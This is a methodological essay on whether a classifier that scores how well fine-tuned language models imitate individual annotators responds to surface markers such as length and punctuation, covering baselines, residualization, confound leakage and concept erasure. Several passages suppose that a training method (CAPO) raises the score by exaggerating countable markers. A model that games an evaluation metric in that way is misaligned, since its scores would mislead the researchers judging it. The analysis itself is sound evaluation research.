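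Researchers who want to know what the annotator classifier responds to should therefore also test it on small groups of texts. On VariErr, accuracy for groups of one to five is low enough that a drop would be easy to see. R2 is harder to test this way because groups of three already reach 96%, so single texts give the most useful comparison.

Small groups also make better use of a small test set, because an annotator's 100 test explanations can form 20 separate groups of five but only five separate groups of 20. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on decoding brain recordings, notes that averaging more trials leaves fewer examples and usually makes the measured accuracy more variable.

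Identifying an author from one text is difficult but feasible. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 32% of the stories and 31% of the Reddit comments for which it gave an answer. Because VariErr explanations are short, results for single explanations will be noisier. They are still worth having alongside the results for larger groups, since a marker that matters at every group size is harder to dismiss.

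### Averaging in training and averaging in testing

The group classifier uses averages in both training and testing. Chen and colleagues separated the effects of the two by comparing three setups: training and testing on groups, training on single texts but testing on groups, and training on groups but testing on single texts.

Classifiers trained and tested on groups of texts were generally the most accurate, and GC confidence uses this setup. Classifiers trained on single texts also improved as the test groups grew, but usually leveled off at a lower accuracy. Classifiers trained on groups often became less accurate on single texts as the training groups grew.

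Averaging at test time helps even without retraining because logistic regression adds up weighted numbers. Before the group vector is rescaled to length 1, its score for an annotator is simply the average of the scores that its texts would receive separately:

$$w_a \cdot \bar{x} + b_a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w_a \cdot x_i + b_a\right)$$

Averaging partly cancels the noise in those scores, as it did for word counts. It brings a similar gain with brain recordings. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) used a decoder trained on single recordings to recognize which letter a participant was writing. For one participant, accuracy rose from 45% on single recordings to 78% on averages of eight.

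Other kinds of classifier can react differently. Dauber and colleagues ran a comparable experiment with code by 15 programmers, using averages of 15 fragments. Accuracy was 80% with no averaging and 98% when both the training and test fragments were averaged. Averaging only the test fragments lowered it to about 60%, and averaging only the training fragments to less than 30%. They used a random forest, which makes many yes-or-no decisions about whether a feature is above some threshold. Averaged fragments probably have values that rarely occur in single ones, so thresholds learned from one kind don't suit the other.

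If the existing 20-text classifier is less accurate on single explanations, the cause may be the mismatch between training on groups of 20 and testing on single texts, rather than a lack of individual habits in the explanations. The simplest solution is to train a separate classifier for each group size. Another is to train one classifier on a mixture, as *Disentangling EEG Signals for Visual Decoding* (2026) did when matching brain recordings to the images people were viewing. Half of each training batch was single recordings and half was averages of four, and the model did better on both single and averaged recordings than models trained on only one kind.

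## Measuring how much the markers can do alone

A classifier trained only on surface markers can show how much they could contribute to recognition. Chen and colleagues trained one for single explanations, using the 20 countable features on which the annotators had shown stable differences.

### The 20 features

| Family | Features | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Length and structure | Characters, words, sentences, words per sentence, type-token ratio | A sentence ends at a period, question mark or exclamation mark. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. |
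| Stance words | Modal, hedging, certainty, task and judgment words | Share of the explanation's words that are on a fixed list. The modal list is "must", "should", "could", "would", "might", "may", "can", "need", "shall" and "will". |
| Connectives and person | Negation, causal words, conditional words, first person | Present or absent. First person means "I", "my" or "me". |
| Punctuation and quotation | Quotation marks, question marks, parentheses, direct quotation | Number of single and double quotation marks; present or absent for the others. |
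| Input reuse | Overlap with each of the two input texts | Share of the input text's words, except very common ones, that also occur in the explanation. |

To detect direct quotation, the program takes a 15-character piece of the input starting at every fifth character, then checks whether the explanation contains any of these pieces. The copied words don't need to be in quotation marks.

Several features are crude. The count of quotation marks includes apostrophes, so "doesn't" adds one. The negation feature matches only "not", "no", "never", "neither" and "nor", so it misses "doesn't". Two annotators who write "The context doesn't say" and "The context does not say" make the same point but differ on both features.

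The first-person feature leaves out "we", so annotator 2's habitual "we do not know" is not counted as first person. "Only" counts as a conditional word, even in "The context only mentions". The period after the initial in "Henry R. Wray" is counted as the end of a sentence, so annotator 0's explanation of the phone-number item becomes two sentences averaging six words each.

An explanation can also easily count as direct quotation by accident. If the input contains "newspaper preprints", any explanation that uses the phrase counts as quoting, because its 19 characters are just long enough to guarantee a match. Phrases of 15 to 18 characters count only if they start at the right place in the input. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 15-character rule is a heuristic.

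Better counts would probably make a marker-only classifier stronger. But some of these features reflect more than style. An annotator often needs "not" to say that evidence is missing, and overlap with the premise depends partly on which evidence the annotator cites, so a classifier that uses only these 20 numbers can still pick up traces of label choice and reasoning.

### Results for single explanations

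Chen and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the responses to 250 items and tested them on the responses to the other 250. The table shows how often each regression identified the right annotator.

| Classifier input | VariErr | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 features | 50.2% | 76.7% |
| $E_1$ (input, label and explanation) | 41.9% | 76.6% |
| $E_2$ (label and explanation) | 52.9% | 86.7% |
| $E_4$ ($E_2$ with the input's direction removed) | 56.5% | 87.5% |

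Guessing would give 25%, and on both datasets the features alone achieve about four-fifths of $E_4$'s improvement over that. They also beat $E_1$ on VariErr, although $E_1$ has 768 numbers and covers the whole text.

The comparison with $E_4$ is uneven because the embedded text includes the label, while the features come only from the explanation. Some of the embedding's lead may therefore reflect label choice.

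On VariErr, almost all of that lead comes from annotators 0 and 2. $E_4$ identified 128 of annotator 0's 230 test explanations, compared with 104 for the features, and 134 of annotator 2's 224, compared with 103. For annotator 1, $E_4$ identified 103 of 233 and the features identified 102. For annotator 3, who writes things like "Irrelevant.", the figures were 159 and 157 out of 241. The extra information about annotator 2 could be a way of reasoning, or it could be the phrase "we do not know", which the first-person feature misses.

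On R2, more than half of $E_4$'s lead over the features comes from annotator 1, whom $E_4$ identified in 237 of 250 cases and the features in 177. This annotator mostly gave low scores and often wrote stock phrases such as "The same topic." The embedding has access to both the score and the stock phrases, while the features capture little of either.

### The missing result for groups of 20

GC confidence uses groups of 20 texts, but Chen and colleagues report no marker-only classifier for groups of that size. They tested different group sizes only with the embeddings.

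The embedding results allow a rough guess at how accurate the features would be on VariErr with groups of 20 texts. As groups grew from one text to 20, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 75.6% with $E_1$, and from 52.0% to 90.5% with $E_3$, the version that subtracts the input's embedding. The features start between those two, at 50.2%. If averaging helped them about as much, they would reach somewhere in the 80s. They could do better, since a classifier with 20 inputs needs less training data than one with 768, or worse, since several of the features overlap.

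If the real figure were around 90%, markers alone could tell batches of human explanations apart nearly as well as $E_4$ does. A high GC confidence could then come from a model that had copied only countable habits. If the figure were 60%, most of what makes a batch recognizable would have to be something other than these 20 features, though it could still be vocabulary or label choice.

Applying the marker-only classifier to the models' outputs would be even more useful. If it was much less confident about CAPO's outputs than about human texts, while the $E_4$ classifier was about equally confident in both, the outputs would be recognizable through something other than the 20 markers. If the marker-only classifier was also equally confident in both, the markers alone could account for the score.

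Chen and colleagues subtracted from $E_4$ the part that a regression can predict from the markers, but that test measures what remains without the markers, not how much the markers can do alone.

### What a marker-only baseline can establish

The reasoning behind this kind of baseline comes largely from natural language inference, the task used in VariErr. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model to label sentence pairs from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, a model shouldn't do much better than one that always picks the most common label.

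On SNLI, a large dataset in which crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, the hypothesis-only model was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. It beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets, and on one of them it also beat the best published result, 86.6% to 80.6%. Some words in the hypotheses occurred mainly with one label, so the model could use them to predict the label.

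Researchers still use the method, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026). But a successful baseline shows only that a shortcut exists. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models given both sentences use it. They edited the context so that a model without access to it would fail, but models with access still got most of these items right. A broader follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that full-input models sometimes do rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

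Detectors of machine-written text clearly show the same gap. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave a logistic regression 27 surface features, none of which identified a particular word. On ten collections of scientific texts, its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect. They treated this as evidence about the data and used their re-wrapping experiment to test the detectors. As a control, they made the same kind of edit using formatting typical of machine texts.

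Unlike the public detector that often reversed its decisions, RADAR, another public detector, hardly reacted on abstracts from arXiv, a repository of research papers, even though four formatting features were almost enough to sort them. A third model, DeBERTa, couldn't have used the line breaks because it discards them when it splits text into pieces. Still, the surface-feature baseline was a good warning sign. For the detector that relied most on formatting, the baseline's score on a collection and the detector's reliance on formatting had a rank correlation of 0.94.

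A similar experiment would work for some of the annotators' markers. A researcher could remove the quotation marks and parentheses from a batch of explanations, without changing any words, and see whether GC confidence changes. Modal words such as "could" are harder to test this way, because any edit to them changes the wording.

A weak marker-only result would be inconclusive too. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by copying every SNLI item three times, giving each copy a different label, and replacing its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can't do better than chance on this dataset, but a model that reads the premise can label every item correctly without any inference. They then built a version with code words split between the premise and the hypothesis, so that only the two together revealed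 the label.

Feng and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in the real SNLI data. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, and a model with the full text reached 88.3%. In one item, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added noun was "camera". Children near a camera were smiling in similar training items, so that word alone suggested a contradiction.

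Annotators' markers and labels could combine in the same way. Suppose two annotators both choose contradiction half the time and use negation in half of their explanations, but one uses negation only when choosing contradiction and the other only when choosing a different label. The frequencies of negation and contradiction wouldn't distinguish them, but a classifier that sees both in each response could separate them perfectly, still using a trivial clue. The 20 features also leave out many other markers, including favorite words such as "irrelevant", so the metric could still reward surface markers even if these features gave poor results.

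### How closely the models match the markers

Feature KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an annotator's test explanations and the model's, averaged over the 20 features, so a lower value means a closer match. To calculate it, Chen and colleagues sort continuous features, such as length, into fixed bins and add a small amount to every bin so that none is empty.

Fine-tuning makes the match much closer. For Qwen3-4B on VariErr, Feature KL was 2.394 with the base prompt, 0.476 with a profile and examples, and 0.084 after SFT. GC confidence rose across the same three conditions. We would expect this if the classifier responded mainly to markers, but also if training improved the markers and the reasoning together.

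The two measures part ways between SFT and CAPO.

| Model and dataset | Feature KL, SFT | Feature KL, CAPO | Change | GC confidence, SFT | GC confidence, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, VariErr | 0.084 | 0.081 | −4% | 0.845 | 0.867 |
| Qwen3-4B, R2 | 0.130 | 0.112 | −14% | 0.929 | 0.964 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, VariErr | 0.113 | 0.121 | +7% | 0.909 | 0.924 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, R2 | 0.118 | 0.187 | +59% | 0.963 | 0.985 |

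The VariErr changes are probably too small to interpret. Each annotator has only 100 test explanations, and two independent samples of that size from the same person would differ by chance, with an expected divergence of roughly 0.04 for a feature with five bins. Chen and colleagues don't report how much an annotator's own texts diverge between samples, so it is hard to know how close to zero a perfect imitation would get.

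For Qwen3-4B on R2, two features account for about three-quarters of the net fall in divergence across all 20 features. The divergence in length in characters fell from 0.169 to 0.026, and in parentheses from 0.194 to 0.057. On VariErr, the three improvements that Chen and colleagues list, in sentence length, modal words and judgment words, add up to almost three times the net fall, so the other 17 features must have become worse on balance.

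Chen and colleagues take the improvements across several kinds of feature as partial reassurance that CAPO isn't just amplifying one marker. This is evidence against length explaining everything. But length, modal words and parentheses are all surface markers, so matching them more closely isn't evidence that a model reasons more like the annotator.

The result for Llama-3.2-3B on R2 is more revealing, because the outputs became easier to recognize even though their markers moved further from the annotators' own. The classifier may have been responding to something the 20 features don't capture, which could be reasoning but could also be vocabulary or the score itself. Comparing markers only among responses with the same label would remove some of this ambiguity.

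The other explanation is that CAPO exaggerated the markers. Feature KL can't rule this out, because it rises whether a model uses a marker too little or too much. In the earlier example, a model that used a marker in 10% of explanations instead of 30% had a divergence of 0.15. Using it in 60% would give a similar divergence, 0.18, but would probably make the model easier to recognize, provided the other annotators use the marker less often.

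Chen and colleagues report that modal words were among the features that became less aligned in this case, and that CAPO sometimes over-corrects length. Both observations would fit exaggeration, but neither shows whether the model used too many modal words or too few. The average for each marker would help settle this. If CAPO pushed an annotator's markers past the annotator's real average and away from everyone else's, exaggeration would be the better explanation.

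The size of the increase is less reliable than its direction. Chen and colleagues trained four other versions of CAPO for this model and dataset, with stricter or looser rules about how similar the scores in a training pair had to be. These versions had a Feature KL between 0.136 and 0.153, well below the main version's 0.187 but above SFT's 0.118. All four also had higher GC confidence than SFT. The two measures therefore conflict in all five versions, although the 59% figure may be specific to a single training run.

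### People and text detectors rely on markers too

Human judges can also rely on surface markers, so replacing the classifier with them wouldn't automatically solve the problem. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether job, dating and host profiles were written by a person or an AI. In the three main experiments, they were right only 50% to 52% of the time. They tended to attribute a profile to a person if it was longer, used the first person or mentioned family, but none of these cues was significantly associated with the real source.

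Jakesch and colleagues then trained models to predict these judgments and used the models to select AI-written profiles. New participants judged the selected profiles to be human-written 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles that people had written. An ImiScore above 1 would be a similar result, with a classifier judging instead of people.

The cues are sometimes accurate. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected short justifications of moral decisions from people and from two GPT-3.5 models, and asked 230 other people which were which. These judges were right 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. Length, typing errors and first-person wording influenced their answers, and the human-written justifications were in fact shorter, with more errors and more use of the first person.

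Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 shorten one model's answers and add typing errors. Participants' accuracy then fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Length and errors no longer predicted their judgments, but first-person wording still did. Words associated with sacrificing one person to save others also helped predict which answers participants attributed to AI, so some may have noticed the model's moral outlook. That cue is closer to reasoning than a typing error is, though a simple word count can detect it.

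Software detectors can score well using surface markers alone. *Generative AI Detection Using Simple Feature Selection and SVM* (Larson, 2025) describes a competition entry that counted only 40 common words and word pairs, such as "the" and "of the", and 15 punctuation patterns. On the validation data, its average score across five measures was 85.0 out of 100 with punctuation alone and 94.9 with all the features. On the competition's test data, the average dropped to 81.4, below the 85.6 of the organizers' simple word-frequency baseline. Markers that separate human from AI text in one collection may work much less well in another.

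More recent results are similar. *SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) used 97 features of punctuation, spacing and formatting to detect text from 17 language models, with an average AUROC of 0.983. The detector would therefore rank a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one about 98% of the time. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the features that helped detectors most on familiar data were the most vulnerable to changes in subject, formatting and length.

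These results show what markers can do, and two other studies come closer to showing that full detectors use them. In *SV-Detect* (2026), a baseline with only stylistic features reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82 on one benchmark and 0.88 to 0.91 on another. The baseline's most influential features overlapped substantially with the words that an analysis of the full detector's internals singled out.

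The other study, *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025), also measured what happens to meaning. The researchers had nine language models imitate social media users' replies, and trained a classifier based on the language model BERT to tell the imitations from real replies. The classifier was right at least 85% of the time when the models had only a description of the user, and 70% to 80% of the time after the researchers improved the prompts and fine-tuned some models. A separate classifier, which used mostly countable features, relied heavily on word count, average word length and, on Twitter, hashtags.

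Pagan and colleagues then generated 20 candidate replies to each message and used the feature-based classifier to choose the most human-looking one. This typically reduced the BERT classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points. The BERT classifier had never seen the feature counts, so it was probably responding to the same markers or to something correlated with them. But the selected replies were less similar in meaning to what the user had written than replies based on the description alone. On Reddit, the median similarity was 0.19 instead of 0.25.

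## Removing the markers and retraining the classifier

If an imitation can look more human while its meaning moves further from what the person wrote, one test is to remove the markers and see how much of the score remains. Chen and colleagues propose this test, marker ablation, for their own metric. They argue that if CAPO still scored higher than SFT with a classifier retrained without the markers, that would be stronger evidence that the model has learned regularities in the annotator's reasoning rather than merely exaggerated the markers.

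Their list of markers to remove includes length but not the number of words per sentence, so it probably needs to be longer. VariErr explanations are usually one sentence, so the number of words per sentence is usually the total number of words. Removing length but keeping words per sentence would achieve very little.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. The existing classifier was fitted to texts with markers, so a drop in its confidence when the markers are removed gives some evidence of what the original score depended on. A retrained classifier can use other differences between the annotators, so it tests whether such differences exist and whether the model has copied them. Even if the score is high after retraining, the original score could still have come mostly from markers.

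The classifier's input is an embedding of 768 numbers rather than the 20 countable features, so a researcher cannot remove a marker by deleting a column. None of the 768 numbers is the length or the number of modal words, and traces of both may be spread across all of them. The researcher has to subtract the traces from the embedding, change the texts and embed them again, or select texts whose markers do not differ.

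### Subtracting what the markers predict

Residualization is the cheapest option. The researcher counts the markers in every human training text, fits a regression that predicts each number of the embedding from those counts, and subtracts the prediction. Write $X$ for the embeddings and $Z$ for the markers, with one row per text and every column centered on zero. The regression finds coefficients $B$, and the classifier then gets

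$$R = X - ZB$$

For a generated text, the researcher counts its markers and subtracts using the same $B$. All this takes seconds on a laptop.

Chen and colleagues used ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients. The penalty keeps the estimates stable when markers overlap, as characters and words do, but it also means that the regression removes too little. The ridge solution satisfies

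$$Z^\top R = \lambda B$$

The left side measures how much the remainder still varies with each marker, and it is zero only if there is no penalty or nothing to remove. With a mild penalty, this remaining variation is small, but averaging 20 texts makes small, consistent differences easier to detect.

The same regression can also show what the original classifier relied on, without any retraining. For one text, call the part of the embedding that the markers predict $\hat{x}$. Because logistic regression adds up weighted numbers, its score for annotator $a$ splits exactly into two parts, apart from the constant:

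$$w_a \cdot x = w_a \cdot \hat{x} + w_a \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

A researcher could average each part separately over SFT's outputs and CAPO's outputs. If almost all of CAPO's lead came from the first part, the lead would be due to markers or something correlated with them.

### What the two versions of the paper report

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, only proposed the retraining test. A later version adds a residualization check. Chen and colleagues fitted ridge regressions on the human training texts and subtracted the predicted part from $E_4$, in two variants. In both, accuracy on human texts was 0.98 on VariErr and 1.00 on R2. Some differences between CAPO and SFT became weaker, chiefly on R2, but the paper has no table of scores for the generated texts. Chen and colleagues also don't say whether they retrained the classifier on the residualized embeddings, and they still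 describe retraining without markers as a future test.

The classifier's high accuracy on human texts is weaker evidence than it seems. With groups of 20, it was already almost always right on them, so even a large loss of information would barely lower its accuracy. Losing a marker as informative as everything else combined would be roughly like halving the group size. On VariErr, halving groups from 20 texts to 10 lowers accuracy by only 1.5 to 4 percentage points, depending on the classifier's training texts. Groups of five would have been a better test on VariErr, because the classifier trained only on the training split gets 83.8% of them right, leaving room for a visible drop.

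The accuracy figures also come from human texts, not model outputs. Suppose annotator 3 is recognizable both from short explanations and from the word "irrelevant". After the researcher removes length, the classifier can still identify annotator 3's own texts from the vocabulary. A model that had copied only the length would no longer be recognizable as annotator 3, but this would not affect the classifier's accuracy on human texts. So the check supports the claim that these annotators differ in more than the linear traces of their markers, but it doesn't establish that the models reproduce those other differences.

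Label choice may account for some of what remains, since Chen and colleagues did not include the label among the features they removed. This matters most on R2, where the annotators' scores differ so much.

Only the weakened differences in this check bear on the models, and they suggest that the scores reward markers. On R2, CAPO had brought the length of Qwen3-4B's explanations and their use of parentheses much closer to the annotators', so it would not be surprising if part of its gain disappeared with those features. But without the figures, readers can't tell whether the gain shrank by a tenth or vanished. The gain could also have shrunk because the regression removed more than markers.

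### Subtraction can add information about the markers

Residualization can also make the unwanted information easier to use. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Confound-leakage*, studied the method in machine learning for medicine and other fields, where it is the usual way to remove an unwanted influence. For example, a classifier that diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from speech shouldn't rely on signs of depression, which often accompanies the disorder. They found that removing depression by regression led to overestimates of such a classifier's accuracy.

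Hamdan and colleagues' clearest demonstration is an extreme case, in which the variable they removed was the answer the model had to predict. A small decision tree predicted whether bank customers would subscribe to a term deposit, with an AUROC of 0.75. The AUROC rose to 0.98 after the removal, which should have made prediction harder. The features had hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.99 between the old and new versions. Hamdan and colleagues then shuffled each feature to break any real connection with the answer. The tree scored 0.52, close to chance, on the shuffled features, and 0.98 after they applied the same removal to those features.

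A yes-or-no feature illustrates the mechanism. Suppose 50% of one group's texts and 51% of another's contain "not", and a researcher removes the difference by subtracting each group's average. The values become −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group, and −0.51 and 0.49 in the second. The averages are now equal, but the exact value always identifies the group. A decision tree can separate the groups by placing cutoffs between these values.

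Hamdan and colleagues found such increases with every type of nonlinear model they tried, on five to eight of ten benchmark datasets. When they removed weaker confounds, whose correlation with the answer was 0.2 to 0.8, they saw signs of leakage on five of the ten.

The group classifier is a logistic regression, which couldn't exploit the four values above. When two groups have the same average, the best weight it can give the feature is zero. But it isn't immune if a marker affects the embedding in a nonlinear way. Imagine that annotator A always writes 12 words, while annotator B writes 4 words half the time and 20 words the other half. One number in the embedding is 1 for explanations of fewer than five words and 0 for all others. With equally many texts from both annotators, an ordinary regression on length gives these results:

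| Explanation | Before removal | Predicted from length | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 12 words | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B, 4 words | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B, 20 words | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the removal, the best rule would identify the right annotator for 75% of single explanations. Afterwards, a cutoff at zero is right every time. The new values are uncorrelated with length, so a linear check would suggest the removal had worked. A nonlinear check would find the problem, because the new value shows whether an explanation has 12 words.

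Accuracy can increase after removal because of leakage or because removing noise exposes a real signal. Hamdan and colleagues suggest two checks to distinguish these causes. One is the shuffling described above. The other trains the model only on the predicted part, $ZB$. If this part predicts the answer better than the original features do, the removal has probably leaked. The second check can be more sensitive. In a simulation where the feature and the answer were related only through the confound, removal raised the R² of a decision tree from 0.29 to 0.42. Shuffled features gave no sign of leakage, with an R² of −0.01, but the predicted part alone reached 0.51.

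For the VariErr annotators, the second check would probably detect no leak. The predicted part is a linear function of the markers, and a logistic regression on the markers identified 50.2% of single explanations, less than the 56.5% for $E_4$. However, neither check would detect the leak in the table, where a logistic regression would perform at chance on both the shuffled and the predicted values. A rise in human accuracy after removal is therefore a warning sign even if neither check detects a leak.

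### Removal can take the reasoning too

Residualization subtracts everything that varies with a marker, including reasoning that the annotator expresses through it. The more closely the two are correlated, the more reasoning it removes. Hong and colleagues' coder found that annotator 0 pointed to missing information in 44% of explanations and annotator 2 in 28%. Suppose every such explanation contains a negation, as in "is not mentioned", and one in five of the others does too. Annotator 0 would then use negation in 55% of explanations and annotator 2 in 42%, purely because they reason differently.

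A regression on negation would remove about 59% of the difference in how often they point to missing information. An ideal classifier that used only this habit would then classify about 68% of groups of 20 correctly, down from 77%. If a model had copied the habit faithfully, its score would also fall, and a researcher might conclude that the model had copied only negation.

A regression that pools the texts of all the annotators can even remove part of a difference that has nothing to do with the marker. Suppose annotator A averages 10 words and annotator B averages 14, each with a standard deviation of 4, and B's way of reasoning adds 1 to one number in B's embeddings, whatever the length of the text. Because B's texts are longer and also have the higher number, the pooled regression finds a slope of 0.05 per word. Subtracting the fitted effect of length shrinks the difference between A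 and B by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, a fifth of the difference due to reasoning. It also makes the number vary with length within each annotator's texts, which it didn't before, so A's longer explanations now have lower values than A's shorter ones.

The researcher can solve this second problem by subtracting each annotator's averages from both the markers and the embeddings before fitting the regression. The slope then reflects only how an annotator's longer explanations differ from the same annotator's shorter ones, and in this example it would be zero.

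It doesn't help with annotator 2's "could", though, because no regression can divide the word's effect into a stylistic part and a logical part.

### Erasing directions from the embedding

Another approach is to delete the directions in the embedding that carry the markers, much as $E_4$ deletes the direction of the input. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear model to predict a marker from the embedding, deletes the direction that model uses, and repeats until no linear model does better than guessing. This can take many rounds, and each round deletes more of the embedding.

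LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does the same job in one step. A linear model can't predict a marker if the marker has zero covariance with every number in the embedding. LEACE calculates the smallest change, on average, that makes all those covariances zero. Let $c$ be the list of covariances between one marker and the embedding's numbers. If those numbers were uncorrelated with each other and had equal variances, the formula for a centered embedding would be

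$$x' = x - \frac{c \cdot x}{c \cdot c}\,c$$

Real embeddings don't meet that condition, so LEACE transforms them to meet it, deletes the direction, and then reverses the transformation. With 20 markers, it deletes at most 20 of the 768 dimensions.

Both methods have an advantage over residualization: they calculate the new embedding from the old one without using the text's marker counts, so they can't add information about the markers that the embedding didn't already contain. The drawback is that they delete a direction from every text's embedding. If "could" and leaving a question open lie in the same direction, both are removed, even from explanations that leave a question open without using "could".

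The guarantee is also limited to linear prediction from single texts, on the data used to fit the method. VariErr has only 1,055 human training texts for 768 dimensions, so the estimated covariances are noisy and the erasure will be only approximate on new texts. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after the erasure may bring back some of the correlation.

Nonlinear erasure can remove more marker information than linear erasure. One common design trains a network to transform the embeddings so that a second network, trained alongside it, can't recover the markers. But a different network may still recover them, and the training needs far more text than these datasets contain.

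Marker removal also shouldn't be complete, because anyone who knows the annotators' habits can guess roughly how long a batch's explanations are from who wrote it. If the average markers of 20 explanations are enough to identify the annotator, as they may well be on R2, an embedding with no information about those markers couldn't identify the annotator either, however distinctive that person's reasoning was. A sensible goal is therefore to remove marker information within each annotator, so that the embedding of a batch by annotator 2 doesn't reveal whether its explanations are longer than that annotator's usual ones.

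### Editing the texts

A researcher can avoid these calculations by changing the words and embedding the new texts. The simplest method is masking, in which a program strips quotation marks and replaces "I" or "could" with a neutral symbol. Masking takes almost no effort and gives the same result every time. But the symbols may become markers themselves, because a text with two of them still shows that it had two modal words. Masking also can't hide a text's length. Deleting the words instead often damages the sentence. One of annotator 2's explanations would become "The man be grabbed by Jon, but also slip from him."

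A language model can instead rewrite every explanation in one uniform style while keeping its content. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, did this with high-school mathematics solutions after finding that language models grade real students' work less accurately than AI-written solutions to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the student solutions, compared with 12.8% of the AI-written ones. One possible reason was that students write less tidily.

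To test this, Mao and colleagues took 72 student solutions on which the judge had been at least two points off and had each one rewritten like a textbook solution. The judge was still at least two points off on 64 (88.9%). It matched the expert's score exactly on two, up from none. Untidy presentation therefore seems to explain little of the problem in these cases. The eight improvements may not all be due to the new style. The researchers had selected cases with large errors, so some scores might have moved closer to the expert's if the judge had graded the same text again.

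The judge was grading mathematics, not recognizing a writer, so the result doesn't predict what would happen with annotators, and the method is more useful here. The rewriting model saw the student's solution but not the problem, which made it harder for the model to correct mistakes or fill in gaps. Its instructions were to keep every step, error and omission in the original order and change only notation, layout and wording. For annotators, the equivalent would be to show the rewriting model the explanation without the premise and hypothesis.

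Mao and colleagues' instruction to turn vague expressions into precise mathematical language would have to be dropped, because annotator 2's "could" is deliberately vague. Very short explanations are also a problem. The rewriting model can't turn "Irrelevant." into a ten-word sentence without adding an argument that annotator 3 never gave.

Rewriting can also leave traces of its own. Mao and colleagues measured how well a language model could predict the next step in the students' faulty reasoning. This score fell from 0.110 to 0.060 after rewriting. If rewriting had just made the solutions more like AI text, the score should have risen toward the 0.327 measured for AI-written errors.

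A second rewritten version can serve as a control. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether low-effort reasoning in training examples makes models more willing to follow harmful requests. They had GPT-4o-mini produce two versions of the same worked solutions, similar in length, one edited to include the low-effort patterns and the other to remove them. Harmful responses became more frequent in all eight models trained on the first version, and less frequent in five of the eight trained on the second. Length can't explain that difference, and neither can the fact that a model edited the texts.

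One version of each annotator explanation would neutralize the markers, and the other would paraphrase the explanation but keep them. If the classifier did much worse on the first version than on the second, the cause would be the missing markers, or reasoning that disappeared with them, rather than rewriting in general. VariErr has 1,855 human responses, plus 400 test outputs for each model and method, so the rewriting would take little work. Having people check a sample to see whether the reasons were still there would take more.

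### Comparing texts with similar markers

The remaining option is to keep the words and embeddings as they are, but train and test the classifier on texts that have similar markers. For example, the researcher can compare 12-word explanations without a modal word only with each other. The classifier then can't use those markers, because they no longer differ between annotators.

There is too little data to match texts exactly on all 20 features. Even five yes-or-no markers produce 32 combinations, which leaves an average of about eight VariErr training texts per annotator in each.

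Matching also favors unusual texts. Annotator 0 writes the longest explanations on average, and annotator 3 sometimes writes only "Irrelevant." To match their lengths, a researcher would have to keep annotator 0's shortest explanations and annotator 3's longest, and drop many of the explanations most typical of each. Hamdan and colleagues mention that such stratification can also introduce information about the confound, and can inflate test accuracy by discarding the cases that are hardest to classify.

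A looser form may still be worthwhile. Since the group classifier uses only averages, a researcher could assemble batches of 20 so that every annotator's batches have about the same average length and the same number of modal words. This would keep many more texts, and the sentences would still be the annotators' own.

### A procedure for the test

Chen and colleagues have released their code, evaluation scripts and training configurations, which other researchers could use to run the full test. It might go as follows:

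1. Choose two sets of markers in advance. A mild set would contain features that rarely carry an argument, such as length, punctuation and first-person wording. A strict set would add modal words, negation, overlap with the input and the rest of the 20 features.
2. Fit the removal on human training texts only, using differences within each annotator. If generated texts were included, the method might remove whatever distinguishes CAPO from SFT, which is the thing to be measured.
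3. On human texts that played no part in the fitting, try to predict the markers from the new embeddings, with both a linear model and a nonlinear one. Do this separately for each annotator, since a model could otherwise guess the length by recognizing the writer.
4. Retrain the classifier on the new embeddings for groups of one, five and 20 texts, and record its accuracy on human texts as well as its confidence in the outputs of SFT and CAPO.
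5. Repeat the retraining many times after removing random directions that account for as much of the variation in the embeddings as the markers did. Any removal can lower the scores, so only a loss beyond this range is evidence about the markers.
6. Report how the gap between CAPO and SFT changes, with intervals from resampling the test items.

The last step needs some care because confidence can't exceed 1. On R2, Qwen3-4B scored 0.929 after SFT and 0.964 after CAPO. Suppose removing the markers lowered both scores by one unit of log-odds. They would fall to about 0.83 and 0.91, and the gap would grow from 0.035 to 0.08, even though the removal had affected both methods equally. Log-odds should therefore appear alongside the probabilities.

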